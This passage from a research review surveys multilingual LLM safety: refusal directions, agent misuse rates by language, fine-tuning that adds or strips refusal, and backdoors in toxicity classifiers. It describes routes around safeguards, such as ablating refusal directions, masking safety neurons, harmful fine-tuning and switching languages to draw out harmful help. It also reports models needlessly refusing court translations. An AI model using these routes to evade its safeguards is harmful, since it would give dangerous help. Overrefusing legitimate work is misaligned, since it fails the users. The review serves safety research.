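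The choice of safe prompts is probably the most important difference. Wang and colleagues, Aziz and colleagues and Ivanova used translations of the same prompts in every language. Oppong and colleagues instead took their English safe prompts from a prompt-safety dataset, their Twi ones from a collection of sentences for training translation systems, and those for the other languages from collections of instructions. Each difference vector therefore mixes the effect of harmful content with the effects of topic, style and source. If topic, style and source have a large effect that varies between languages, the vectors will point in different directions even if the model represents harm the same way in all of them.

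This also weakens another of their findings. The cosines between the vectors for literal and culturally adapted questions were 0.95 to 0.996, which they interpret as evidence that the model groups the two by meaning. But they subtracted the same safe mean from both, so whatever distinguishes that safe set appears in both vectors and makes them look more alike.

The filter on refusal scores may matter as well. Wang and colleagues estimated each direction only from harmful prompts the model was inclined to refuse, so they were comparing refusals with refusals. Oppong and colleagues describe no such filter. In a language where the model rarely refuses, it would be about to answer most of their harmful prompts, and we shouldn't expect those to resemble English prompts it refuses. But the filter can't explain why the English direction transfers, because Wang and colleagues removed that direction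 on all 572 test prompts in each language, including those the models would have answered anyway.

Oppong and colleagues also report their main results for layer 16 in all three models. Aziz and colleagues found that removing their direction reduced refusal most at layer 10 in Llama and layer 15 in Qwen, and Ivanova's results suggest that the best layer also depends on the language.

Geometry and interventions could give different answers even with identical prompts and layers. Ivanova measured both in one model, and her results for Bashkir show this. Bashkir's cosine was near zero, so its retained component would be about zero too. But removing the English direction eliminated 81% of the model's remaining refusals in Bashkir, and adding it more than halved compliance. A low retained component can therefore mean that harmful requests in a language don't push the model along the English refusal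 direction, even though the direction still controls refusal when something else pushes the model along it.

Most of the results fit the explanation that the models have a refusal mechanism that works in many languages, but how strongly a harmful request activates it depends on the language. On this reading, the signal is strong enough to trigger refusal in German, usually strong enough in Belarusian, and rarely strong enough in Bashkir. Llama's results for Swahili fit this pattern, because native speakers also judged that it refused better in Swahili than in the other three African languages. For Twi and Hausa, the explanation is only a guess until someone adds the English direction while a model reads harmful requests in those languages and checks that it still answers harmless ones.

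### More than one direction

A single direction may not account for every refusal, even in English. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between refusals that come from safety training and refusals in general contexts. For the general kind, even five directions together did not fully capture the behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. The direction that transfers between languages comes from openly harmful requests, such as asking for help with a crime, so we can't assume that a model uses the same direction when it declines to follow an instruction planted in an email.

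Krasnodębska and colleagues provide some evidence that removing a refusal direction doesn't always affect languages equally. They started their training experiments with a version of Llama-3.1-8B from which other developers had permanently removed the refusal direction. This model gave harmful answers to 79.0% of the prompts in Polish and 74.7% in English, but only 49.7% in French and 26.2% in German. Wang and colleagues' method had raised compliance in German to around 90% or more.

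The two measures differ, since Krasnodębska and colleagues counted harmful answers and Wang and colleagues counted any response that wasn't a refusal. Ivanova reports both for Belarusian after removing the English direction: 91% of responses were harmful answers and almost 100% weren't refusals. A gap of that size wouldn't explain the German result. Poor language ability wouldn't either, since Llama writes German well. Either the permanent removal was incomplete in German, or German refusals in this model depend partly on something other than the removed direction.

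### Harmful requests to agents

An agent can do harm through its actions as well as its answers. If refusal weakens outside English, we would expect agents to carry out more harmful tasks in other languages, but the evidence from 2026 is mixed.

*Helpful to a Fault* tested three agents on 44 harmful tasks from the AgentHarm benchmark, in English and six other languages. A simulated user tried up to ten approaches to each task over several turns. The paper estimated hazard ratios to compare languages. A ratio of 1.5 for French means that, when all previous approaches have failed, the next one is 1.5 times as likely to succeed in French as in English. The table shows the 95% confidence intervals.

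| Language | Qwen3-Next | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.76–1.20 | 0.73–1.38 | 0.84–1.29 |
| French | 0.95–1.44 | 0.84–1.53 | 1.04–1.64 |
| Ukrainian | 0.73–1.16 | 0.83–1.65 | 1.11–1.79 |
| Hindi | 0.62–0.98 | 0.98–1.95 | 0.94–1.58 |
| Urdu | 0.80–1.35 | 0.79–1.47 | 1.18–2.08 |
| Telugu | 0.44–0.74 | 0.87–1.69 | 0.72–1.37 |

Gemini was easier to misuse in French, Ukrainian and Urdu than in English, while Qwen was harder to misuse in Hindi and Telugu. GPT-5.1 showed no clear differences, but its intervals are wide enough that Hindi, for example, could be almost twice as risky as English. No language clearly raised the risk in more than one model.

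Weaker ability in some languages could hide weaker refusal, so the researchers also ran harmless versions of the tasks. The agents did about equally well in every language; Qwen, for instance, scored 79.2% in English and 76.2% in Telugu. But judging from the conversation logs, Qwen's low ratios seemed to come mainly from imperfect tool use in Hindi and Telugu, so they don't show that it refused more often. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* found agents less capable in Telugu than in English at both harmless and malicious tasks, and suggests that attackers could exploit this to bypass safety mechanisms. It also reports that a judge model failed one response in English but passed it in Telugu, so grading errors can create differences between languages too.

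*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) reports a clearer effect from a larger experiment. Ten models received 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a web page containing material that would help. A model could refuse to open the page, or open it and then refuse to help. On average, the models opened the page 46.9% of the time when the request was in English and 67.4% of the time across six other languages. All ten models had a higher average rate across those six languages than in English.

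Four commercial models opened a page for about 95% of harmless requests in both English and Igbo, a language of Nigeria, but the share for harmful requests rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo. The models had therefore not simply become more willing to open any page. The result also held for the Igbo translations that passed the strictest check of meaning.

After a model opened the page, its behavior depended on how well it handled the language. The overall rate of harmful answers is roughly the share of requests for which the model opened the page times the share of those that ended in a harmful answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5, this rate was about 9% in English and 62% in Igbo. For the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B, it fell from about 26% in English to 11% in Swahili, even though the model opened the page for 98% of Swahili requests. Nawal and colleagues found that, in small models, harmful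 answers became less common mainly on requests the model failed to understand.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) ran into the same problem when it tested Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful requests in six languages. It excluded requests for copyrighted song lyrics, because the model could reproduce English lyrics but couldn't write fluent Yoruba ones. Counting the model's failures in Yoruba as refusals would have made it look safer than it was.

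The two agent experiments differ in ways that could explain much of the disagreement. AgentHarm tasks require a series of correct tool calls, so an agent has many chances to fail, while opening a page takes only one call. Nawal and colleagues also included Igbo, Lao and Haitian Creole, which have much less text online than French or Hindi. Compared with English, the models opened pages for harmful requests 26 percentage points more often in the four lower-resource languages, but only 9 points more often in Chinese and Hindi. These differences don't explain all of the disagreement, because the four commercial models also gave harmful answers more often after opening a page in response to a Chinese or Hindi request.

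Neither experiment looked inside the models. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, did so for harmful tool calls, which a model can make even while refusing in words. They sampled four responses to each prompt and recorded the share z that contained a harmful call. They then weighted each prompt's activation A by how far z was from the average for its language, z̄_l:

d = Σ_l (1/N_l) Σ_i (z_{i,l} − z̄_l) A_{i,l}

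N_l is the number of prompts in language l. The weights sum to zero within each language, so anything all prompts in a language share, such as its script, cancels out. The result, scaled to length 1, points towards whatever distinguishes prompts that lead to harmful calls from those that don't.

Bonás and colleagues built this direction from five languages and used it to steer models in a sixth, Arabic. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of responses with a harmful tool call fell by 22 percentage points. At least part of what leads a model to take a harmful action therefore seems to have a causal effect across languages. They tested only in English whether the steered models could still make legitimate tool calls, so the effect on legitimate calls in Arabic is unknown.

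## Fine-tuning experiments: does safety training, or its loss, spread between languages?

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, whereas steering affects the model only while researchers apply it. Fine-tuning experiments can therefore show what happens when a developer teaches refusal in one language and people then use the model in another. Gains in safety usually spread between languages, though often incompletely. Training a model on harmful examples in one language can weaken refusal in every other language, but the effects of harmless training data and hidden triggers have varied much more between languages.

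### Preference tuning in one language

Many of these experiments use preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses a fixed set of pairs. In online methods, the model writes new responses during training, and a reward model, trained to predict which responses people prefer, scores them.

Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, tuned a model for general helpfulness rather than safety. They started from Aya-23-8B and used 50,000 prompts, either all in English or split evenly among English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese. GPT-4-Turbo then compared the tuned model's responses with the original's. These are the results in languages missing from the training data, leaving out ties:

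| Training data | Method | Tuned model better | Original better |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | DPO | 42.9% | 40.9% |
| English | Online | 46.3% | 39.3% |
| Five languages | DPO | 43.3% | 39.5% |
| Five languages | Online | 54.9% | 35.5% |

Training on English data alone helped a little. With the online method, using five languages instead widened the tuned model's lead from about 7 points to 19, but with DPO it made little difference. The comparison isn't exact, because 22 of the model's 23 languages were missing from the English data and 18 from the five-language data. When Dang and colleagues spread the prompts over all 23 languages, the online model's win rate in English rose from 47.5% to 53.0%, even though only about 2,000 prompts were in English.

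Reward models also work across languages. *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that English reward models beat those trained in the target language by an average of 3–4% on a multilingual benchmark. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) found in human comparisons that a reward model from another language sometimes improved a model more than a target-language reward model did.

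### Suppressing toxic text

In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) found that training models in English to avoid toxic text made them much less toxic across 17 languages, and traced the effect to particular neurons. They trained the models on 24,576 English pairs, then had each model continue each toxic prompt 25 times. In mGPT, which has 1.3 billion parameters, the chance of at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. It fell from 64.2% to 20.1% in Llama-3-8B and from 56.8% to 23.2% in Aya-23-8B. The drops in these larger models may be smaller because the researchers trained less than 2% of the parameters.

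To explain the transfer, they examined mGPT's feed-forward blocks, whose output is a sum over neurons:

MLP(x) = Σ_j σ(k_j · x) v_j

The vector k_j determines how strongly neuron j responds to the activation x, the function σ turns that response into the neuron's activity, and v_j is what the neuron adds to the residual stream. Li and colleagues trained a toxicity probe on English comments and picked the 100 vectors v_j closest to the probe's direction. Of the 100 corresponding neurons, 36 were active when the model continued toxic English prompts. Some of them promoted sexual or political words in several languages at once.

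Turning down these 36 neurons, out of 196,608, cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. The English training had also reduced their activity in every language. The neurons are therefore shared in that they causally affect toxicity across languages, and training in one language can change their activity in others.

The benefit still varied by language, and in mGPT the reductions were smallest in Hindi, Korean and Czech. Reductions were larger in languages where the model's representation of a sentence was more often closest to that of its English translation (r = 0.73).

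### Teaching refusal

Li and colleagues contrast their result with earlier studies in which English refusal training transferred poorly, even to Chinese. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested refusal training on a version of Llama-3.1-8B whose refusal direction other developers had removed. They trained a separate copy on each of 12 European languages, using DPO on harmful prompts, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. Before training, the model gave harmful answers to 59.4% of test prompts on average. The table gives the rates after training for six of the copies, with averages calculated from the full results.

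| Training language | Same language | Average of the other 11 | Highest in another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9% | 2.7% | 6.2% (Latvian) |
| French | 1.1% | 3.7% | 13.4% (Italian) |
| German | 1.2% | 6.2% | 16.3% (Latvian) |
| Polish | 3.4% | 8.6% | 19.6% (Latvian) |
| Lithuanian | 5.0% | 16.0% | 26.6% (English) |
| Latvian | 8.1% | 22.0% | 35.0% (English) |

Refusal spread from every training language, but English was the best source and Latvian the worst. The copy trained on Latvian did worst in English, so a model knowing a language well doesn't by itself make that language easy to protect. Ivanova found a similar asymmetry with refusal directions.

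Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training only in English doesn't make a model safe in other languages. After English-only training, their 70-billion-parameter model still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of prompts in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. Training on all 12 languages, with 12 times as much data, reduced these rates to 1.5% and 0.7%. In the 8-billion-parameter model, however, English data alone gave a lower average rate (2.5%) than data in all 12 languages (3.5%). Both models had also been able to refuse before that ability was removed, and restoring a lost ability may be easier than teaching a new one.

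In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) trained on many more languages, 44 in total, and one of their test sets covered 60. They took harmful English prompts, replaced the harmful phrases with labelled gaps, translated the rest, and filled the gaps with harmful phrases in the target language. They also filled the same gaps with harmless phrases to make matching prompts that a model should answer.

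On that test set, the share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer fell from 15.9% to 2.0% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 21.5% to 2.9% in Olmo-3-7B. Safety improved nearly as much in languages absent from training as in those included. Training on English alone might not have worked as well, because a new language is more likely to have a close relative among the 44 training languages.

Both models refused more harmless prompts after the training. Olmo's refusal rate rose from 2.7% to 19.8%, while Llama's rose only from 4.5% to 5.3%. Some of these refusals may have been reasonable, since human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked. Llama's score on a maths test also fell from 84.0% to 68.5%.

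English isn't always the safest language to begin with. Neuwinger and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B gave unsafe answers to 13.0% of the original English prompts and 5.3% of the translated ones. Olmo-3.1-32B did better in English, giving unsafe answers to none of the original prompts and 13.7% of the translated ones.

### Safety neurons shared with English

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, searched for the neurons behind refusal and then trained only those. They looked in the attention heads, where they count each row of the query, key and value matrices, and each column of the output matrix, as a neuron. They measured a neuron's importance on a set of prompts D by switching it off:

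I(N, D) = average over x in D of ‖M(x) − M_N(x)‖

M(x) is the model's output embedding for prompt x, and M_N(x) is the same embedding with neuron N switched off. They then found the shared neurons in four steps:

1. In each language, measure every neuron's importance on 802 jailbreak prompts with refusals and on 1,000 ordinary prompts with normal answers.
2. In each layer, list the top 3% of neurons for each set.
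3. Remove from the jailbreak list every neuron that is also on the ordinary list. The lists overlap by more than 90%, so fewer than 0.3% of neurons remain. These are the language's safety neurons.
4. Keep those that are also safety neurons in English. For a language l, the shared set is SS_l = MS_l ∩ MS_English, where MS stands for a language's own safety neurons.

To test whether refusal depends on these neurons, the researchers masked them (switched them off) while the model answered harmful prompts. On the benchmark AdvBench-x, masking the shared neurons raised Qwen3-8B's attack success rate in non-English languages by 9.46 points, from 18.14% to 27.60%. Masking random neurons raised it by 0.26 points. The table compares this with masking all of a language's safety neurons, showing changes in percentage points. It also includes a second benchmark, MultiJail.

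| Neurons masked | Languages tested | Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-x | Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench-x | Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All safety neurons | All | +25.85 | +32.56 | +36.76 | +36.01 |
| Random | All | −0.22 | +2.68 | +1.32 | +2.81 |
| Shared with English | Non-English | +9.46 | +11.85 | +6.35 | +5.66 |
| Random | Non-English | +0.26 | +0.95 | +0.03 | +1.38 |

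The shared neurons therefore have a causal effect on refusal in other languages. Zhang and colleagues describe this effect as comparable to masking all the safety neurons, but it is only about a third as large in Qwen and a sixth as large in Llama. A smaller effect is to be expected, since the shared neurons are a subset of the safety neurons, but it counts against their claim that the other languages have no defences of their own and rely strictly on the English ones.

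The method can't establish that English is the hub, because it defines sharing relative to English. A neuron that matters for refusal in Korean and Thai but not in English would count as language-specific. To test the claim, researchers could mask the neurons that Korean and Thai share with each other but not with English. They could also mask an equal number of Korean safety neurons that English doesn't share, which would be a stricter control than masking random neurons, since most of those matter little for anything.

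### Training only the English safety neurons

Zhang and colleagues then translated the 802 English prompts and refusals into other languages and trained on all the versions together. They updated only the English safety neurons:

θ_new = θ − η(m ⊙ ∇L)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, η is the step size and ∇L is the gradient of the training loss. The mask m is 1 for the parameters of English safety neurons and 0 for all others, so over 99% of the model stays fixed. The baselines were training on English data alone and training randomly chosen neurons on the translated data. The table shows average attack success rates in English and six other languages.

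| Model and benchmark | Before | English data only | Translated data, random neurons | Translated data, English safety neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, AdvBench-x | 7.8% | 42.9% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, MultiJail | 10.9% | 23.5% | 5.1% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-x | 15.6% | 12.2% | 9.6% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 19.9% | 21.7% | 19.5% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench-x | 30.2% | 7.2% | 5.2% | 0.2% |
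| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | 31.5% | 11.0% | 13.1% | 2.2% |

Training the English safety neurons on translated data worked best in every case. Training random neurons instead achieved more than four-fifths of the improvement on AdvBench-x in Gemma and Llama, so much of the benefit there must come from the translated data rather than the choice of neurons. The choice mattered most in Qwen, where training random neurons barely changed the MultiJail rate. Training the whole model made it almost as safe, but Gemma's score on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 79.0% to 12.9%. The score was 79.4% when only the safety neurons were trained.

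Training on English data alone gave erratic results and made Gemma much less safe. This may not be a general pattern, because *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), which trains shared safety "pathways", reports an attack success rate of only 1.16% on AdvBench-x for Gemma-2-9B after training on high-resource data alone. Qwen3-8B did worse, with 5.88% on AdvBench-x and 23.39% on MultiJail. In both papers, Qwen still answered more than a fifth of the MultiJail prompts after training on high-resource data.

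Zhang and colleagues also left one language at a time out of the safety training data for Llama-3.1-8B. When they left out Bengali, attack success in Bengali still fell from 66% to 13% on one benchmark and from 73% to 15% on the other. With Bengali included, the rates were about 6% and 1%. Most of the gain therefore didn't require Bengali examples, but including them still helped. As with the 44-language training, the transfer came from several languages, including Nepali, which is related to Bengali.

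### Losing refusal through harmful training

In *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) studied whether the loss of safety training spreads between languages. They trained Qwen-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests in one language at a time. Refusal weakened in all nine languages tested, including Arabic, Bengali and Tagalog, but the models could still answer ordinary questions in several languages.

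Their explanation is that the languages share the parameters that support refusal. For each parameter, they multiplied its change during training by the gradient of the loss on harmful examples in a given language:

importance = |Δθ_i · ∂L/∂θ_i|

They then listed the most important parameters for each language and measured how much the lists overlapped. Some overlap is inevitable because every list for a given model uses the same changes Δθ_i, so they also made lists from harmless examples for comparison.

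| Model | Language of harmful training | Overlap among harmful examples in several languages | Overlap between harmful and harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-7B | English | 45.8% | 36.2% |
| Qwen-2-7B | Italian | 44.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen-2-7B | Chinese | 40.7% | 36.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | English | 97.9% | 49.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | French | 59.5% | 52.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hindi | 57.0% | 50.8% |

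Harmful examples in different languages depend on more of the same parameters than harmful and harmless examples do. The difference is only 4 to 10 points, except in Llama after English training, so much of the overlap isn't specific to safety. When Poppi and colleagues froze the parameters they had found, harmful training still weakened refusal by changing others.

### Harmless data in nine languages

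A developer can also weaken refusal by accident. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, generated 1,000 harmless English examples and translated them into eight languages, including Spanish and Irish. They fine-tuned six models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on one language at a time, then gave them 440 harmful prompts in English and in the tuning language. The table shows how often the smallest model in each family complied before and after tuning.

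| Model | Tuning language | Tested in English | Tested in the tuning language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2% → 65.5% | – |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5% → 38.4% | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
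| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2% → 69.8% | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

In Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, Hindi data weakened refusal in English more than English data did. Qwen3-0.6B complied with fewer harmful requests, but also with fewer harmless ones, so its general ability had probably deteriorated.

Larger models followed other patterns. Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful prompts in Portuguese after tuning on Portuguese, but tuning it on languages other than English generally made it comply with fewer harmful prompts in English. Llama-3.2-3B complied with more harmful prompts in English whatever the tuning language, but its compliance in the tuning language rose for only four of the nine languages.

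Scores on a short version of MMLU didn't predict these changes in compliance. Compliance rose in both Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, although scores rose in Gemma and fell in Llama. The amount of internal change didn't predict compliance either. Hawkins and colleagues computed a direction similar to the refusal direction before and after tuning, and measured how far it had moved. Tuning on English data moved it furthest in five of the six models but often changed compliance least.

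The experiments used a fairly aggressive training setting to bring out the effect. With a gentler one, Gemma-3-1B's compliance in English still rose, from 30.2% to 44.1% after English tuning and to 44.8% after Hindi tuning. The experiments tested each model only in English and its tuning language, so we can't tell whether Portuguese data also weakens refusal in, say, Greek.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden trigger planted in a model through its training data. In *Char-mander Buse mBackdoor!*, Beniwal, Panda and Singh (2025) planted backdoors in models that rate the toxicity of text, so that the models rate a harmless sentence as toxic if it contains the trigger. They planted each backdoor in one of six languages and tested it in all six.

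For one trigger, the backdoor's average success rate in the five languages other than the training language was about 66% in Gemma-7B, 11% in Llama-3.1-8B and 1% in Aya-8B. The paper's own averages include the training language. Transfer also depended on direction. In Gemma, a backdoor planted in English worked in Hindi 93% of the time, but one planted in Hindi worked in English less than 1% of the time.

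Beniwal and colleagues attribute the differences to the models' architectures and the languages in their pretraining data, though three models are too few to separate these causes. The trigger was the same string of characters in every language, so recognizing it required no translation. Where the backdoor failed to spread, the model's response to the trigger must also have depended on the language of the rest of the sentence.

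### Why losses might spread further than gains

Damage to a shared component affects every language that uses it, but a new safeguard helps only languages whose inputs activate it strongly enough. In the simplified refusal example, harmful requests score 4 in English, 3.6 in German and 0.4 in the low-resource language, and the model refuses above 2. If harmful training multiplies every score by 0.4, the scores fall to 1.6 in English and 1.44 in German, so the model stops refusing in both. If safety training doubles the original scores, the low-resource score rises only to 0.8, and the model still answers harmful requests in that language.

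Some of the data fit this account. Harmful training in one language weakened refusal in all nine languages that Poppi and colleagues tested, while English refusal training left the 70-billion-parameter Llama with large gaps in Slovenian and Slovak. Li and colleagues also found a correlation that fits, in which languages that the model represented more like English gained more from English training.

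But no study has measured gains and losses in safety in the same model, with the same languages and amount of data. The comparison also depends on how safe each model was at the start. If a model already refuses nearly all harmful requests, safety training can improve it only slightly, while harmful fine-tuning can make it much worse. The models that Poppi and colleagues damaged began with harmful-answer rates below 10% in the languages they report in detail. It would be fairer to express each change as a share of the largest change possible, as Ivanova did for refusal directions.

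There are also clear exceptions in both directions. English refusal training brought the 8-billion-parameter Llama's rate of harmful answers below 7% in all 12 European languages, though it used many more examples than the harmful training did. Gemma-3-4B's loss of refusal after tuning on other languages generally didn't spread to English.

The training in the toxicity experiment made the models safer, and its effect still spread widely between languages. It worked by reducing the activity of neurons that many languages share, which is mechanically similar to damaging a shared refusal feature. This suggests that training that suppresses something harmful might carry over more easily than training that has to connect new inputs to a refusal. That difference may be what matters, rather than whether the models gain or lose safety.

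Resistance to prompt injection would probably need the second kind of training, which none of these experiments attempted. If English training connected Qwen3-8B's internal signal of an injection to the agent's behaviour, the benefit should reach Chinese sooner than languages in which injections produce only a weak signal, because the English probe works fairly well in Chinese.

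## When the request and the answer are in different languages

A model usually answers in the language of the request, so most multilingual safety tests change the language of the request and the answer at once. If a model gives harmful help in Hindi, it may have processed the Hindi request differently, or it may refuse less readily when writing in Hindi. Researchers can separate these causes by asking in English for an answer in Hindi.

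### Two predictions

Wang and colleagues found that one refusal direction works in many languages, and the features that set the output language act mainly in late layers. This suggests that a model should refuse about equally often whatever answer language the user requests, if its shared middle layers determine whether it complies and later layers set the language.

The rival prediction is that the model should refuse less when asked to answer in a language other than English. Safety training may mostly have taught the model to produce the first words of a refusal, such as "I can't", in English. If so, asking for an answer in another language makes those words less likely.

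A simple formula covers both predictions:

log(P(refuse) / P(comply)) = s(request) + b(answer language)

The first prediction implies that b is the same for every language, while the second implies that b is lower for languages whose opening words are weakly trained. If b falls by 1, a refusal rate of 50% drops to 27%, but a rate of 99% drops only to 97%. Tests that use only blatantly harmful requests could therefore miss an effect that is large in borderline cases.

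The first prediction strictly applies only to the first word of the answer. After that, the model's input includes the answer so far, so the answer's language can affect the middle layers too.

### Changing only the answer language

An early test found a small effect. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of ChatGPT Reliability Through Multilingual Inquiries*, Puttaparthi, Tang and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT 30 questions in 121 languages about committing crimes. They then repeated the 1,681 prompts it had refused, this time requesting an answer in a different, randomly chosen language. ChatGPT gave harmful help in 27 cases (1.61%), or about 2.5% excluding the 36.7% of answers that were irrelevant or hard to understand. Some of the 27 failures may be chance variation, because the researchers didn't also repeat the prompts without the language request.

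Nawal and colleagues ran a more controlled test in their experiment with harmful web pages. They kept the request in English, translated the page, and told the model to answer either in English or in the page's language. The table shows how often the answer was harmful, counting only cases where the model opened the page under both instructions.

| Models | Page language | Answer in English | Answer in page language |
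|---|---|---|---|
| Four commercial models | Chinese, Hindi | 51.9% | 64.2% |
| Four commercial models | Igbo, Swahili | 48.5% | 49.9% |
| Two open models, 27–31B | Chinese, Hindi | 53.8% | 66.3% |
| Two open models, 27–31B | Igbo, Swahili | 60.0% | 59.2% |
| Four open models, 3–14B | Chinese, Hindi | 81.4% | 79.6% |
| Four open models, 3–14B | Igbo, Swahili | 78.6% | 65.4% |

Harmful answers clearly increased when the commercial models answered in Chinese or Hindi. Their refusal rate fell by 8 to 10 points in these languages, enough to account for most of the increase. The grader's language ability doesn't explain the increase, which was still 10 to 12 points when the team translated the answers into English and graded them again. Translating the page without specifying an answer language produced no consistent increase, and the models mostly kept answering in English.

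When Nawal and colleagues translated the request instead, the commercial models usually answered in the request's language, and harmful answers rose by 22 points in Chinese and 19 in Hindi. The answer language might therefore account for about half of the gap in those two languages. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used pages in different languages and different sets of cases.

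These results contradict the simple form of the first prediction, but the second prediction doesn't fit the results for Igbo and Swahili. The commercial models refused more often when they had to answer in those languages. In Swahili, the refusal rate rose from 30.6% to 48.3%. A short refusal may be easier to write than detailed instructions in a language that a model writes poorly.

The fall among the smallest models doesn't mean they became safer. In an automated audit of their harmless answers in Igbo and Swahili, only 17.9% were refusals. In 79.2%, the model either declined because of the language or failed to produce a usable answer.

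A second experiment tested legitimate translation requests. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court uses language models to translate and summarise rulings, some of which describe violent and sexual crimes in detail. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 100 passages with such descriptions in four languages. The table shows how often four of the models refused to translate a passage or added a disclaimer, by output language. The fifth, Qwen3-32B, did neither.

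| Model | Behaviour | German | French | Italian | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Refusal | 1.9% | 13.6% | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Refusal | 6.6% | 8.2% | 9.0% | 4.4% |
| Apertus-70B | Disclaimer | 3.9% | 5.7% | 2.3% | 20.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Disclaimer | 21.4% | 23.4% | 20.2% | 41.2% |

The output language matters here too, but the pattern differs between models. Wuhrmann and colleagues attribute this to safety training that covers languages unevenly. Llama and GPT-OSS also refused more often when the instruction was in the language of the passage rather than the language of the output.

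When the researchers permanently removed refusal directions from Llama, its refusals fell from 6.8% to zero, with none left in any of the four output languages. These refusals therefore seem to depend on a shared mechanism, even though the output language changes how often they occur. In the formula, removing the directions would lower s, while the differences between output languages would come from b.

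An instruction to answer in Chinese is also part of the input, so it could change the decision in the middle layers. Neither team compared activations under different answer-language instructions, so we can't tell whether the effect arises there or later, when the model selects output words.

### Ability, and the combinations without data

The answer language affects ordinary tasks as well. *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on short tasks, using all 27 combinations of English, Spanish and Chinese for the instruction, the content and the answer. A response succeeded if it was correct, in the right language and in the required format. The success rate was 81.9% for English answers, 71.1% for Spanish and 70.6% for Chinese. Changing the content language moved the rate by at most 2.9 points, and changing the instruction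 language moved it by at most 1.8.

Weaker ability is unlikely to explain the rise in harmful answers that Nawal and colleagues found in Chinese, because it usually makes a model look safer. A length limit can have the same effect. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) points out that non-English scripts need more tokens, so its 768-token limit cut off more of the non-English answers and made them look less harmful.

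For harmful requests, the experiments cover the possible combinations unevenly:

| Request | Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | The usual baseline |
| English | Another language | Nawal and colleagues, in four languages |
| Another language | The same language | Most multilingual refusal tests |
| Another language | English | No controlled test |
| Another language | A third language | Puttaparthi and colleagues, with random pairs |

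The missing test would show whether a request in Yoruba, for example, still gets past a model that has to answer in English. Wuhrmann and colleagues cover this combination only for legitimate requests in German, French and Italian.

There is no data on prompt injection for any combination of request and answer languages. Moon and colleagues varied the languages of the competing instructions but not the language of the answer. The answer language may matter less when an injection succeeds through a tool call, because a command to forward an email has the same format whatever language the agent uses with its user.

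### Steering the output language

Researchers can also change the answer language without changing the prompt. Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this with sparse autoencoder features in *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, a student workshop paper. They scored features much as Deng and colleagues did, using 1,000 sentences in six languages, then added a high-scoring feature's direction, scaled by its score, to the residual stream.

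They first asked three models to translate English sentences without naming the target language. Steering produced the intended language 92% of the time on average, with the best results in late layers. This average is somewhat inflated because the researchers reported only the best feature for each language. Naming the language in the prompt did slightly better and gave translations much closer to the reference. For German in Llama-3.1-8B, BLEU, which measures similarity to the reference, was 37.6 with prompting and 18.3 with steering. Most steered translations were correct, but the models often kept writing meaningless text after them.

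Steering helped more when Llama was given an English passage and had to answer questions about it in another language. The table shows the share of answers in the right language, with the accuracy of those answers in brackets.

| Answer language | Instruction only | Steering only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 36% (75%) | 38% (71%) | 84% (71%) |
| Spanish | 29% (62%) | 80% (55%) | 95% (67%) |
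| Chinese | 20% (65%) | 82% (58%) | 96% (57%) |

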